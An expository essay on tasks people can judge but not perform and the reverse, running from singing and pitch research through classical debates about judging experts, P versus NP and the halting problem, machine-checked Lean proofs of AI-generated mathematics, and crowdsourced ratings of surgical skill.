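# Tasks people can judge but cannot perform, and tasks they can perform but cannot judge

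## What it means to judge a task and to perform it

Judging work and producing it are separate abilities, and a person can have either one without the other. Many people who cannot cook can tell a good meal from a bad one. Some people can do a task well but cannot tell whether someone else has done it well, though this is harder to notice. Both mismatches matter when one party checks another's work, as patients do with doctors, voters with officials, and now people with AI systems. Greek philosophers argued over whether a layman can assess an expert. Psychologists have since measured both mismatches in the laboratory.

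Singing offers a clear example of each kind of task, because an instrument can measure how far a note is from its target. The psychologists Pfordresher and Brown asked 79 people to imitate short, unfamiliar melodies. Ten of them missed the pitches by about a semitone, the step between neighbouring keys on a piano, but they told pitches apart as accurately as the good singers did, according to the review *Acquired and congenital disorders of sung performance*. For those ten, singing in tune is a judge-only task, meaning one on which people can tell good work from bad but cannot produce good work.

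The opposite case is a woman known in the literature as ML. She has congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty in perceiving music without brain damage or hearing loss. Hutchins and Moreno (2013) report in *The Linked Dual Representation model of vocal perception and production* that she cannot hear errors in songs but sings a range of songs at least as well as people without the condition. For her, singing is a perform-only task, meaning one that a person does well but judges poorly.

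### Performing, judging, explaining, specifying

Performing a task means producing work that meets some standard. Judging it means telling whether existing work meets that standard, or which of two pieces comes closer. People often confuse these abilities with two others, explaining and specifying. Explaining means saying how to do the work or what makes it good. Specifying means describing good work beforehand, precisely enough that someone else could produce it.

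In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle compares people who can perform a task but cannot explain it to people who know their way around their own parish but cannot draw or read a map of it. Such people have tacit knowledge, which shows in what they do but which they cannot put into words. Philosophers since Ryle have debated how knowing how to do something relates to knowing facts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* traces this debate to his book.

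Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930s) gives an early example of specifying. The flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes play well and what kind to make. The player cannot build a flute but can say what a good one must do. Many people who can judge a thing cannot specify it. A couple looking for a flat may turn down ten and take the eleventh on sight, though they could not have described what they wanted beforehand.

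Leaving explaining and specifying aside, performing and judging combine in four ways.

| | Can judge it | Cannot judge it |
|---|---|---|
| **Can perform it** | Both: adding up a restaurant bill | Perform only: singing a song learnt by ear in a language one does not speak |
| **Cannot perform it** | Judge only: a diner tasting a soup he could not cook | Neither: translating a contract into a language one does not know |

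Hutchins and Moreno mention a professional version of the foreign song example, a singer who performs a Mozart opera without speaking German. Such a singer may deliver every line correctly and still miss a colleague's mistake.

All four combinations occur among speakers of Hong Kong Cantonese, some of whom merge pairs of tones that others keep apart. *Dissociation of tone merger and congenital amusia in Hong Kong Cantonese* compares several groups of these speakers. One group heard the contrast between two tones but did not produce it, another produced a contrast without hearing it, a third did neither, and the controls did both. The match with the table is slightly inexact because the first two groups had merged different pairs of tones.

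Each cell in the table describes a person on a particular task, so the same person can be in different cells for different tasks. In *Perceptual pitch deficits coexist with pitch production difficulties in music*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2014) studied eight Mandarin speakers who had trouble perceiving the tones of their own language. These speakers imitated musical notes worse than the controls did, but their spoken Mandarin showed no such weakness.

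Whether someone can perform or judge a task also depends on the standard used. In *Action–perception mismatch in tone-deafness*, Loui, Guenther and colleagues played pairs of tones to tone-deaf listeners, who hummed each pair back and then said whether the second tone was higher or lower. Their spoken answers were no better than guessing, but they hummed in the right direction about as often as people with normal pitch hearing. For three of the tone-deaf listeners, the smallest pitch difference they could handle averaged 12.3 hertz when humming and 36.2 hertz when judging, compared with 2.5 and 2.0 for three controls. So these listeners could reproduce differences a third the size of those they could name, but their humming was still about five times coarser than the controls'. They can perform the task but not judge it if the standard is humming in the right direction, and can do neither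 if it is hitting the note. Three people is a very small sample, though the mismatch was statistically significant in each of them.

The two abilities are still related. Hutchins and Peretz gave people a touch-sensitive strip that produced a voice-like tone, so that they could match a pitch with a finger instead of the voice. Among non-musicians, accuracy on the strip correlated modestly (0.4) with accuracy in singing. Only about 5% of the singers had trouble mainly with hearing pitch. Another team trained people to hear smaller pitch differences, but their singing did not improve. Pfordresher and Nolan (2019) reviewed the literature and concluded that the evidence is mixed but on balance favours a split between perceiving pitch and singing it.

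### Three senses of "judging is easier"

People often say that judging is easier than doing, and they may mean any of three things. Judging may take the same person less time or effort than performing. More people may be able to judge than to perform. Or a person may be able to recognise better work than he or she can produce. The pitch experiments are evidence for the third claim. Almost everyone matched a note better with the strip than with their voice, in many cases more than ten times better, so they could hear pitch much more accurately than they could sing it.

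Someone who can judge a task faster than they can perform it may still be unable to judge work better than their own. A student with school French might need an afternoon to translate a page into English but only ten minutes to check a classmate's version. The student checks the classmate's work well, because wrong tenses and missing words stand out. The student then checks a professional's translation, which renders a French phrase that literally means "other cats to whip" as "bigger fish to fry". The student knows the French word for cat and marks an error. Checking was just as quick, but it was limited by the student's own French, and it failed where the professional's translation was better than anything the student could have written.

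The three kinds of ease are useful for different things. When judging takes little effort, it saves the judge work he could have done himself. When many people can judge a task, it is easier to find a judge. Only reach helps someone who has to supervise a person or machine more capable than himself.

### Outcomes, processes and errors

What a person can judge depends a good deal on what they get to see. In outcome judgement, the judge assesses the result, such as whether a thrown ball went in. In process judgement, the judge assesses how the player threw it, before or without seeing where it landed. A layman who is very bad at judging the process may still be good at judging outcomes.

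The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000, experts could judge this claim, but an ordinary person could only guess whether it was right. On the day itself, anyone outdoors in Santa Fe can judge it by looking up, though this means waiting 130 years. Outcomes can also mislead because of luck. A clumsy throw sometimes goes in, and some patients recover despite poor treatment.

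Measuring how good a judge is requires ground truth, meaning the correct verdict established independently of that judge. A frequency meter provides this for the pitch of a sung note. For a poem or an economic policy, the only available comparison may be other people's opinions. The test then measures agreement with those people, who may all be making the same mistake.

Where there is a ground truth, a judge can err by accepting bad work (false acceptance) or rejecting good work (false rejection). Hutchins and Moreno describe a study in which people who heard ten professional singers perform the same song accepted some out-of-tune notes as in tune and rejected some well-tuned ones. Listeners' strictness also varies with the source of the sound. Experienced listeners accept errors of 50 to 70 cents (hundredths of a semitone) from a trained singer, while listeners in studies of synthesised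 tones accept only 10 to 15.

Some arithmetic shows how the two errors interact. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 pieces of work are bad, and that a judge catches 80% of the bad pieces and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones.

- Of the 50 bad pieces, the judge rejects 40 and passes 10.
- Of the 950 good pieces, the judge rejects 95 and passes 855.
- In total the judge passes 865 pieces, of which 10 are bad.

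The judge has reduced the share of bad work from 5% to about 1.2% of accepted work, but 95 of the 135 pieces he rejected were fine. He makes 105 mistakes in total, whereas someone who accepted everything would make only 50. Whether he is worth having depends on how much worse it is to let a bad piece out than to throw a good one away.

The result also depends on how much of the incoming work is bad. If 500 of the 1,000 pieces are bad, the same judge, with the same skill, passes 550, of which 100 (18%) are bad. The work he passes is then far less trustworthy than before.

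### The diner and the doctor

The question of whether outsiders can judge a craft began as a political one. In *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether ordinary citizens should elect magistrates and hold them to account. He first gives the objection that only someone who could have healed a patient is fit to judge whether a doctor has done so. By this reasoning, doctors should answer to doctors, and officials to people who understand government. But he also counts an intelligent person who has studied medicine as a kind of physician, and says such a person can judge as well as the professionals.

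Aristotle then gives two replies. First, the many may be worse judges than experts individually but as good or better as a body, because different people notice different parts of a poem. Second, in some arts the maker is not the only judge, or even the best. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the diner judges a feast better than the cook.

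That strong claim holds best when using a thing reveals the quality that matters. The guest can taste whether the sauce is good, but not whether the fish will later make the diners ill, and the owner of a house may learn about its foundations only when the walls crack. The pilot also isn't a layman. He has a craft of his own, as does Plato's flute-player. Shorey's notes to the *Republic* record Coleridge's objection that a groom knows more about horses than his master does.

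Aristotle takes a different view of music later in the *Politics*. He writes that people who do not perform can hardly be good judges of others' performance, so he wants children to learn to play. He acknowledges that the Spartans reportedly judged melodies correctly without any musical training. He recommends that people practise when young, stop well short of professional virtuosity, and give up playing later if they like. On this view, a judge needs some experience of performing, but much less than the performers he judges.

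Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927) makes the sceptical case that craftsmen can recognise skill only in their own craft. Critias proposes that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates grants for the sake of argument that such knowledge exists, and asks whether someone who had it could tell a real doctor from a quack. To test a doctor, one has to ask about health and disease and check whether what he says is true and what he does is right. Nobody can do this without knowing medicine, so the tester would have to be a doctor too, and a general knowledge of knowledge would not help him. Socrates regrets this, because a city that could reliably find the people who know, and hand each matter over to them, would be run without error.

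His argument is about process judgement, since his tester examines the doctor's words and acts but never counts how many patients got better. Lane (2024), in a Gresham College lecture on experts and politics, starts from the same Socratic question of how a non-expert can know whom to trust. Goldman tries to answer it by listing five kinds of evidence that a layman can use when two experts disagree: the arguments each one gives, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their competence (including formal credentials), the experts' own interests and biases, and their past records.

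Each of these has problems. A layman cannot check the technical premises of an argument. He may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, but a polished debater can give that impression without knowing more. An expert's interests are easier to find out and can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

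According to Goldman, when one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who repeats whatever the master says is equally likely to agree either way, so his agreement adds no evidence, however many other disciples agree. The same condition applies to Aristotle's crowd, which outperforms its individual members only to the extent that they notice different things.

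Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the layman's best evidence. If an expert repeatedly makes predictions that nobody else can assess at the time, but that everyone can later see came true, the layman has some reason to trust the next one. This avoids Socrates' problem because the layman judges the outcome instead of the process, but it works only in fields where outcomes eventually become visible to everyone.

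People who oversee AI systems face both gaps. They train these systems partly from demonstrations, where a person does the task and the machine learns to imitate it, and partly from comparisons, where a person picks the better of two attempts. On a judge-only task, nobody can supply a good demonstration, so training depends entirely on the overseers' judgments. As the machine improves, they have to judge work further and further beyond what they could do themselves, and it is disputed whether they can. On a perform-only task, the demonstrations are sound but the judgments are unreliable, so an overseer may reward work worse than he would have done himself without noticing.

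## When checking an answer costs less than finding it, and when it costs more

Computer scientists make the comparison between judging and doing exact by counting the steps a computer needs to find an answer and the steps it needs to check one. They then compare how the two counts grow as the problem gets bigger. For thousands of important problems, checking is fast, but nobody knows a fast way to find an answer. Checking is harder than finding for other tasks, where anyone can produce an example in a second but no method can check every example.

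### P, NP and a dinner party

A host is choosing guests from a list of 50 people and must obey 200 rules. Each rule sets a condition for each of three people, such as "Anna comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays away". A guest list obeys a rule if at least one of the rule's three conditions holds. Logicians call this kind of puzzle 3-SAT. They call the people variables, the rules clauses, and a complete guest list an assignment.

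A host is choosing a guest list from 50 people, subject to 200 rules that each name at most three of them. If a friend suggests a list, the host can check it against the rules with at most 600 look-ups, which takes about an hour by hand. Each person either comes or stays away, so there are 2^50 possible lists, or about 10^15. A computer that tested a billion lists a second would need 13 days to try them all. With 100 people and 400 rules, checking a list takes at most 1,200 look-ups, but the same computer would need 40 trillion years to try every list.

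P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does any guest list obey all the rules?" is in NP because a list that obeys them is a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, since a computer that can answer the question in polynomial time needs no certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P, so that a computer could answer a question in polynomial time whenever it can check a certificate for it in polynomial time.

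Another example, from the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, which a computer does instantly. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. A fast method for this problem, 3-SAT or any of the tens of thousands of problems equivalent to them would give a fast method for all of them.

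The definition of NP guarantees a short, easily checked certificate only when a solution exists. If a solver reports that no guest list obeys all the rules, a judge may be unable to confirm it, because nobody knows a general way to prove this with a short certificate. The same is true of claims that an answer is the best possible. A salesman can check that a tour of 40 cities is under 5,000 kilometres by adding up the distances, but he can't tell from the total whether a shorter tour exists.

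### How wide is the gap?

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow, like most of his colleagues, believes that P and NP differ, and he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Gasarch (2026) published notes he had made two years earlier on the reasons for this belief. First, many people have looked for a fast method for problems like 3-SAT and failed. Second, a fast method for one such problem would solve everything in NP, which seems too much to hope for. His notes also used the first reason to support the conjecture that no algorithm could do much better than the known ones on 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. AI-generated work has since refuted that conjecture. Long failure by human researchers is therefore weaker evidence than it looked, but the second reason never applied to 3SUM and is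 unaffected.

As of August 2026, the fastest known method for solving 3-SAT took about 1.307^n steps for n variables, fewer than trying every assignment, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. The table compares this with the number of steps needed to check an answer, assuming four clauses per variable and ignoring the method's overhead.

| Variables | Look-ups to check an assignment | Steps at 1.307^n | Assignments to try |
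|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 | 650,000 | 10^15 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 4 × 10^11 | 10^30 |
| 200 | 2,400 | 2 × 10^23 | 10^60 |

At this rate, every two or three extra variables double the work. Researchers hoped to find algorithms that could handle more extra variables before the work doubled. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that this improvement has a limit: for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If it is true, some fixed number of extra variables, perhaps ten or perhaps a thousand, would double the work whatever the algorithm.

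In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, describes OpenAI's algorithm, whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. This exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables, so the number of extra variables needed to double the work rises without limit. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, and the o(n) in its title means an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both algorithms can also count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

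The gap between finding and checking is now narrower than many theorists had believed, but the new running time still outgrows every polynomial. It also applies only to 3-SAT and its close relatives, not to all of NP. Fortnow points out that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The speed-up also begins only with inputs too large for any computer's memory. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

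A month later, however, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for calculations built from addition and multiplication, are different. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that this doesn't settle whether P and NP differ. Such calculations may be much weaker than ordinary computation, so proving that they cannot do something quickly does not prove that a computer cannot. After the October refutation, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he raised it to 96%.

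Even from a proof, we would learn little about any particular job, because P and NP concern how the work grows in the worst cases. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that they could differ while existing software handles every case people care about. Practical 3-SAT solvers already handle many large inputs, and in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he predicts that the October algorithm will never beat the standard method those solvers use.

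### Easy to make, hard to check

It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and then ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

His argument can start by supposing that a checker could read any program and any input and always answer correctly whether the program would stop. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of another program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if the checker's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, which contradicts the assumption that the checker is always correct.

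Predicting whether a program will stop can be hard even when the program is short and natural. A few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Predicting whether this program stops amounts to settling Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to do for more than 250 years.

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text is written, and some programs have it while others lack it. Printing the number 7 is one such property. Given a program that may or may not stop, one can delete its print commands and add "print 7" as the last line. The new program prints 7 exactly when the old one stops. Anyone who could always tell whether a program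 prints 7 could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing ruled out. The argument for other properties uses a different last line.

Both theorems concern checkers that must answer correctly about every program. They don't rule out a checker that handles most ordinary programs and answers "don't know" for the rest. A buyer can also insist on programs written in a restricted language in which every program eventually stops, or refuse any program that comes without a proof.

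Secret data can also make a result harder to check than to produce, though this is a milder case. Alice's computer can encrypt a holiday photograph with a 256-bit key in a fraction of a second, and the result looks like random noise. Bob receives the file without the key and has to say whether it hides a picture or is only noise. He knows no method much better than trying the roughly 10^77 possible keys. Hashing has a similar effect. It turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and Bob cannot tell from the string alone whether Alice started with a photograph or a shopping list.

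If Alice encrypted the photograph, she can make Bob's job easy by giving him the key. If she hashed it, she can give him the photograph, which he can hash again to compare the strings. The key is a certificate in the sense that defines NP, and the encryption example depends on the same kind of hardness as the dinner party. If P equalled NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast enough to use, Bob could find the key himself, and modern cryptography would no longer be secure. Alice's job is easy because she already has the photograph and only has to encrypt or hash it, while the host has only the rules and must find a list that fits them.

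### Wentworth's argument and Kosoy's reply

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used the halting problem to argue against the idea that verification is generally easier than generation. He thinks people often take this idea from P versus NP. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if P and NP differ, it follows only that verification is easier than generation among those problems, which is a much weaker claim. The halting problem is outside NP. It is trivial to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

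A formal reply, credited to Vanessa Kosoy, begins from the fact that P and NP are classes of decision problems, not of ways to prove answers to them. Fix a decision problem, such as whether a set of dinner rules has a solution. Then allow any proof system for it, provided that the system is sound (no false claim has a proof) and complete (every true claim has one). Kosoy's argument that verifying is never harder than generating takes three steps:

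1. Take any proof system for the problem, and any algorithm that finds a proof in it when one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.
2. Define a new proof system in which every "proof" is a blank page. To verify a blank page, the checker runs the algorithm and accepts if it finds a proof in the old system.
3. The new system is also sound and complete, and verifying in it costs no more than generating did in the old one.

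Kosoy grants that generating proofs can be easier than verifying them when the proof system is fixed. She also regards the result as trivial, since it only restates that P is contained in NP. The substantial claim is that for some problems, verification is feasible in some proof system but generation is infeasible in all of them.

Wentworth and Kosoy are both right, because they mean different things by "generation". Wentworth's generator may write any program, so it can pick an easy one. He has shown that recognising things of a certain kind is not always easier than making one. Kosoy's generator is given a program and has to work out whether it halts. That is impossible in general, so on her reading halting is no longer a case where generating is easier. If a program does halt, the number of steps it takes is a good certificate, because anyone told that it stops after 4,000 steps can run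 it for that long and check. Kosoy has shown that checking the answer to a given question need never be harder than answering it.

Her result is less useful to a supervisor than it sounds, because the checker with the blank page redoes all the work. This puts an upper limit on the effort of judging, but it doesn't help someone who could not have done the work. The certificates that define NP do help such a person. The host can use 600 look-ups to confirm a guest list he could never have found himself, however clever the friend who found it. It therefore matters a great deal to an overseer whether the work comes with evidence he can check. Wentworth and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagree about how often it will in practice, when a client can also send back anything he cannot follow.

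### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians have gone furthest in supplying evidence of this kind. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The check is fast and extremely reliable, even when the proof took decades to find or no human has read it. This lets mathematicians accept proofs from AI systems that outperform them.

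The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians had in mind. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that Lean might therefore be verifying a different theorem from the one intended. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, give an example of how such a mismatch can be easy to miss, from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about how densely spheres can be packed. The proof's bound on density contained a constant that could vary from one packing to another, whereas the intended theorem needed a single constant for all packings, a difference like that between "everyone has a mother" and "someone is everyone's mother".

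AI systems that write formal mathematics make similar mistakes. The system in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) sometimes produced valid proofs of statements weaker than the intended ones, for instance by assuming something the theorem was supposed to derive, or by defining a term so narrowly that it left out intended cases. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) (a "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), experts reviewed about 5,000 lines of machine-written Lean and found that the definitions were the weakest part. They mainly objected that other people could not build on the definitions. This is less serious than a false theorem, but a reader also has to understand the definitions to know what a theorem means.

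On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a complete Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 megabytes and the statements at 55.6 kilobytes, so a person who trusted Lean's kernel to check the proofs could read only about a quarter of one per cent of the material. But the statements relied on 218 definitions written for the release instead of taken from Lean's shared library, whose definitions many mathematicians have reviewed. One result needed its own definitions of a Turing machine and of NP. A reader must check that each definition matches the standard meaning, and few people know both Lean and the relevant branch of mathematics well enough to do so. According to OpenAI's records, an AI agent did the review.

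One of the ten, a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes, led to a public dispute that was still going on four weeks later. A critic alleged that the groups in the construction lacked a property that the conjecture requires, and others found errors in the critique. A complete proof shows that the groups have the property if, as Kallel and El Louadi report, the formal statement includes it and defines it in the standard way. They nonetheless present this as something the kernel could not settle. Their other example of the kernel's limits is better, because the statement defines a second property using only a limited range of mathematical spaces, and only an expert can judge whether that limitation matters.

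They contrast this with an OpenAI result from May, a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shortened version that they had checked themselves, and the result was accepted within weeks. These two cases cannot show that human readers made the difference, because both came from one company and the problems differed too. Not every formal proof needs hundreds of new definitions. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts everything needed to state its main theorems, beyond the shared library, in one file of 170 lines.

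Kallel and El Louadi argue that a machine cannot, even in principle, check whether a formal statement matches the meaning of an informal question. To compare the two mechanically, one would first have to write the question formally, and then someone would have to judge whether that version was faithful. This argument rules out checking by formal deduction alone, but it doesn't show that only a human can do the job. A language model can also read an informal question and form a judgement, although using models as graders brings its own problems. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model matches a paper's theorems with their Lean counterparts. The instructions for auditing *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) recommend easier tests, such as trying definitions on special cases and looking for a suspiciously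 easy proof or disproof, which is a sign that the statement is wrong. These tests catch many errors but cannot show that none are left.

People still do much of this checking. Szeider read the Lean statement for OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found that it correctly expresses the intended claim, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) used an AI assistant to help write the Lean code, and its researchers personally reviewed the statements.

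### Too many answers for the readers

AI systems now produce mathematics faster than people can read it. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems on one night in October. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response to AI. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee of 99 researchers writes that authors can now make progress on important problems without understanding them. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027. The list of submissions shows 1,665.

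Each author may now submit at most five papers. Authors must give their names, the papers are public, and both authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which one of its human authors explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. According to Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees similarly consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them.

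These rules limit the demand on readers' time and replace some of the judging with explaining. A talk is a poor test of whether a result is true, because an author can submit a correct theorem without understanding it, and a fluent speaker can defend a wrong one. The argument for requiring a talk is that somebody should be able to answer for the result. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) argues that when authors cannot explain a paper's claims, there is nobody to consult if those claims fail.

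## People who recognise good work they could not produce

Most human work comes with no proof that a computer can check, yet people still form sound opinions about meals, songs and football matches that are far beyond their own abilities. They can do this for four main reasons. Sometimes the result is plain to see. Sometimes the judge knows what good work is like but lacks the physical ability or the time to produce it. Recognising an answer is usually easier than thinking of one. And many people who each judge poorly may judge well together if their mistakes cancel out.

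### Results anyone can see

Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), showed 30 men films of a professional taking free throws, half of which went in. Ten of the viewers played in Italy's professional league, ten were coaches or sports journalists, and ten were students who had never played. The researchers stopped each film at one of ten points, between 426 and 1,623 milliseconds from the start, and the viewers answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The students, coaches and journalists made almost no errors on the two longest clips, which ended with the ball so close to the basket that they needed to know nothing about shooting. Similarly, people who cannot do a backflip can see whether someone has landed one, and AI researchers later relied on this to train a simulated robot.

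Results help much less when each judge sees only one of them. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* compared patients' online ratings of heart surgeons in five American states with the surgeons' death rates after bypass operations. Of the 614 surgeons, 590 had ratings, and the correlation between ratings and death rates was only -0.06. On average, 1.68% of patients died within 30 days. Even if a surgeon had twice that death rate, about 97 in 100 of his patients would survive the first month, so nearly all of his reviewers would have the same good result to report. The median surgeon had four reviews. The states can tell such surgeons apart only because they count many operations.

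### Hands, time and memory

Some people know exactly what good work is like but cannot carry it out, like the singers who matched notes better with a finger than with their voices. Others lack the time. A historian who will never have ten years to write a history of the Ottoman Empire can read one in a fortnight and notice that the third chapter contradicts the first. These gaps give the least reason to doubt someone's judgment, because the person has the relevant knowledge and lacks only the means to produce the work.

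People may also be unable to produce an answer because they can't retrieve it from memory. Someone trying to think of a word that goes with "playing", "credit" and "report" has to search for it and may fail, but can check "card" in a second once somebody suggests it. The dinner host in the previous section likewise could check a list but not find it.

Recognition has limits too, because people notice only what they have had a reason to notice. In 1979 the psychologists Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams showed Americans 15 drawings of a penny. Only one was correct, and fewer than half of the participants picked it. They had used pennies all their lives but had never needed to learn the details, because colour and size are enough to tell a penny from a dime.

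People can also sometimes tell that an answer exists before they have it. In 1990, Kenneth Bowers and three colleagues tested this with puzzles like the one about "card". They showed people two sets of three words, only one of which had a common associate. People who failed to find the associate still picked the right set more often than chance. In *On the speed of intuition*, Bolte and Goschke (2005) gave people much less time to think. Participants saw three words and had to judge, at a signal, whether the words had a common associate. They did better than chance even with only a second and a half to answer, and even on sets for which they could not name the associate.

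In three experiments, *Intuition in the context of object perception* compared fragmented line drawings of real objects with fragments whose lines the researchers had moved around at random. People told the two apart better than chance, even when they did not recognise the object.

A common explanation is that each clue slightly activates related ideas in memory. Together, the three clues activate "card" too weakly to bring it to mind but strongly enough to create a feeling that the words belong together. Some psychologists add that related words are easier to read and that this ease is faintly pleasant. If so, anything else that made the words pleasant or easy to read could produce the same feeling even when they have no solution.

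The feeling is weak, and it concerns only whether there is something to find. A researcher might use it to choose which of two problems to keep working on, but it wouldn't help him decide which of two proposed solutions is right.

### Adding up weak judges

Weak judgements become more useful when many people's are combined. Suppose 101 judges each pick the better of two things 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. If the same irrelevant feature sways all 101, the vote may be no more accurate than one judge.

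A judge's score combines the true quality of the work, an error shared with the other judges, and an error of the judge's own. Averaging scores reduces the individual errors in proportion to the square root of the number of judges, but does not reduce the shared error. The average of a hundred judges' scores therefore has a tenth of one judge's individual error and all of the shared error.

Trainee surgeons need feedback on their operations, but the experts who could give it have little time to watch films. Researchers therefore began paying strangers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to score surgeons' technique. Chen and colleagues published an early test in 2014, using a single film of a surgeon practising robotic stitching on artificial material. On a scale from 3 to 15, ten experienced surgeons gave it an average of 12.11, the Mechanical Turk workers 12.21,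 and a group of Facebook users 12.06.

A close match on one film cannot show that a crowd tells good work from bad, because a crowd that gave every film a 12 would have done just as well. White, Kowalewski and colleagues addressed this in *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skill* (2015) by filming 49 surgeons doing two practice exercises. About 30 crowd workers and three experts scored each film, and the two groups' average scores again agreed closely.

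Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues moved on to living tissue in *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills* (2015). Twelve surgeons, from novice trainees to faculty, were each filmed stitching up a pig's bladder with a surgical robot. Seven expert surgeons and 50 crowd workers scored each film on five aspects of technique, such as how well the surgeon used both hands, for a total between 5 and 25. The workers earned 75 cents a film. They first had to pick the better surgeon in a pair of practice films, and the researchers discarded anyone who chose wrongly or failed an attention check, which left 487 of 600. The crowd finished in under five hours, while the experts took 14 days. The correlation between the crowd's average scores and the experts' was 0.95, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

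A correlation does not reflect how high the scores are. The crowd gave all twelve surgeons higher scores than the experts did, and it was most generous to the worst. The experts gave their lowest-ranked surgeon 9.00, while the crowd gave that surgeon 15.48. With a pass mark of 15, the experts would have failed four surgeons and the crowd none. The margin of error on the crowd's 15.48 was only about 1.3 points, so nearly all of the gap was error that the workers shared, and hiring more of them would not have helped.

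The crowd ranked the surgeons in roughly the right order, since both groups put the same three at the bottom. Three of the researchers later held shares in C-SATS, which sells crowd ratings of surgery, but they collected these data before the company existed.

Crowds also overrated trainee eye surgeons in all three years of their training. Paley, Grove and colleagues, in *Crowdsourced Assessment of Surgical Skill Proficiency in Cataract Surgery* (2021), had five experts and more than 300 crowd workers score films of cataract operations. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.865. The length of the operation was a slightly better guide to the experts' scores, with a correlation of -0.927, meaning that longer operations tended to score lower. Combining the crowd's scores with the length of the operation gave the best prediction, so the crowd had noticed something besides speed.

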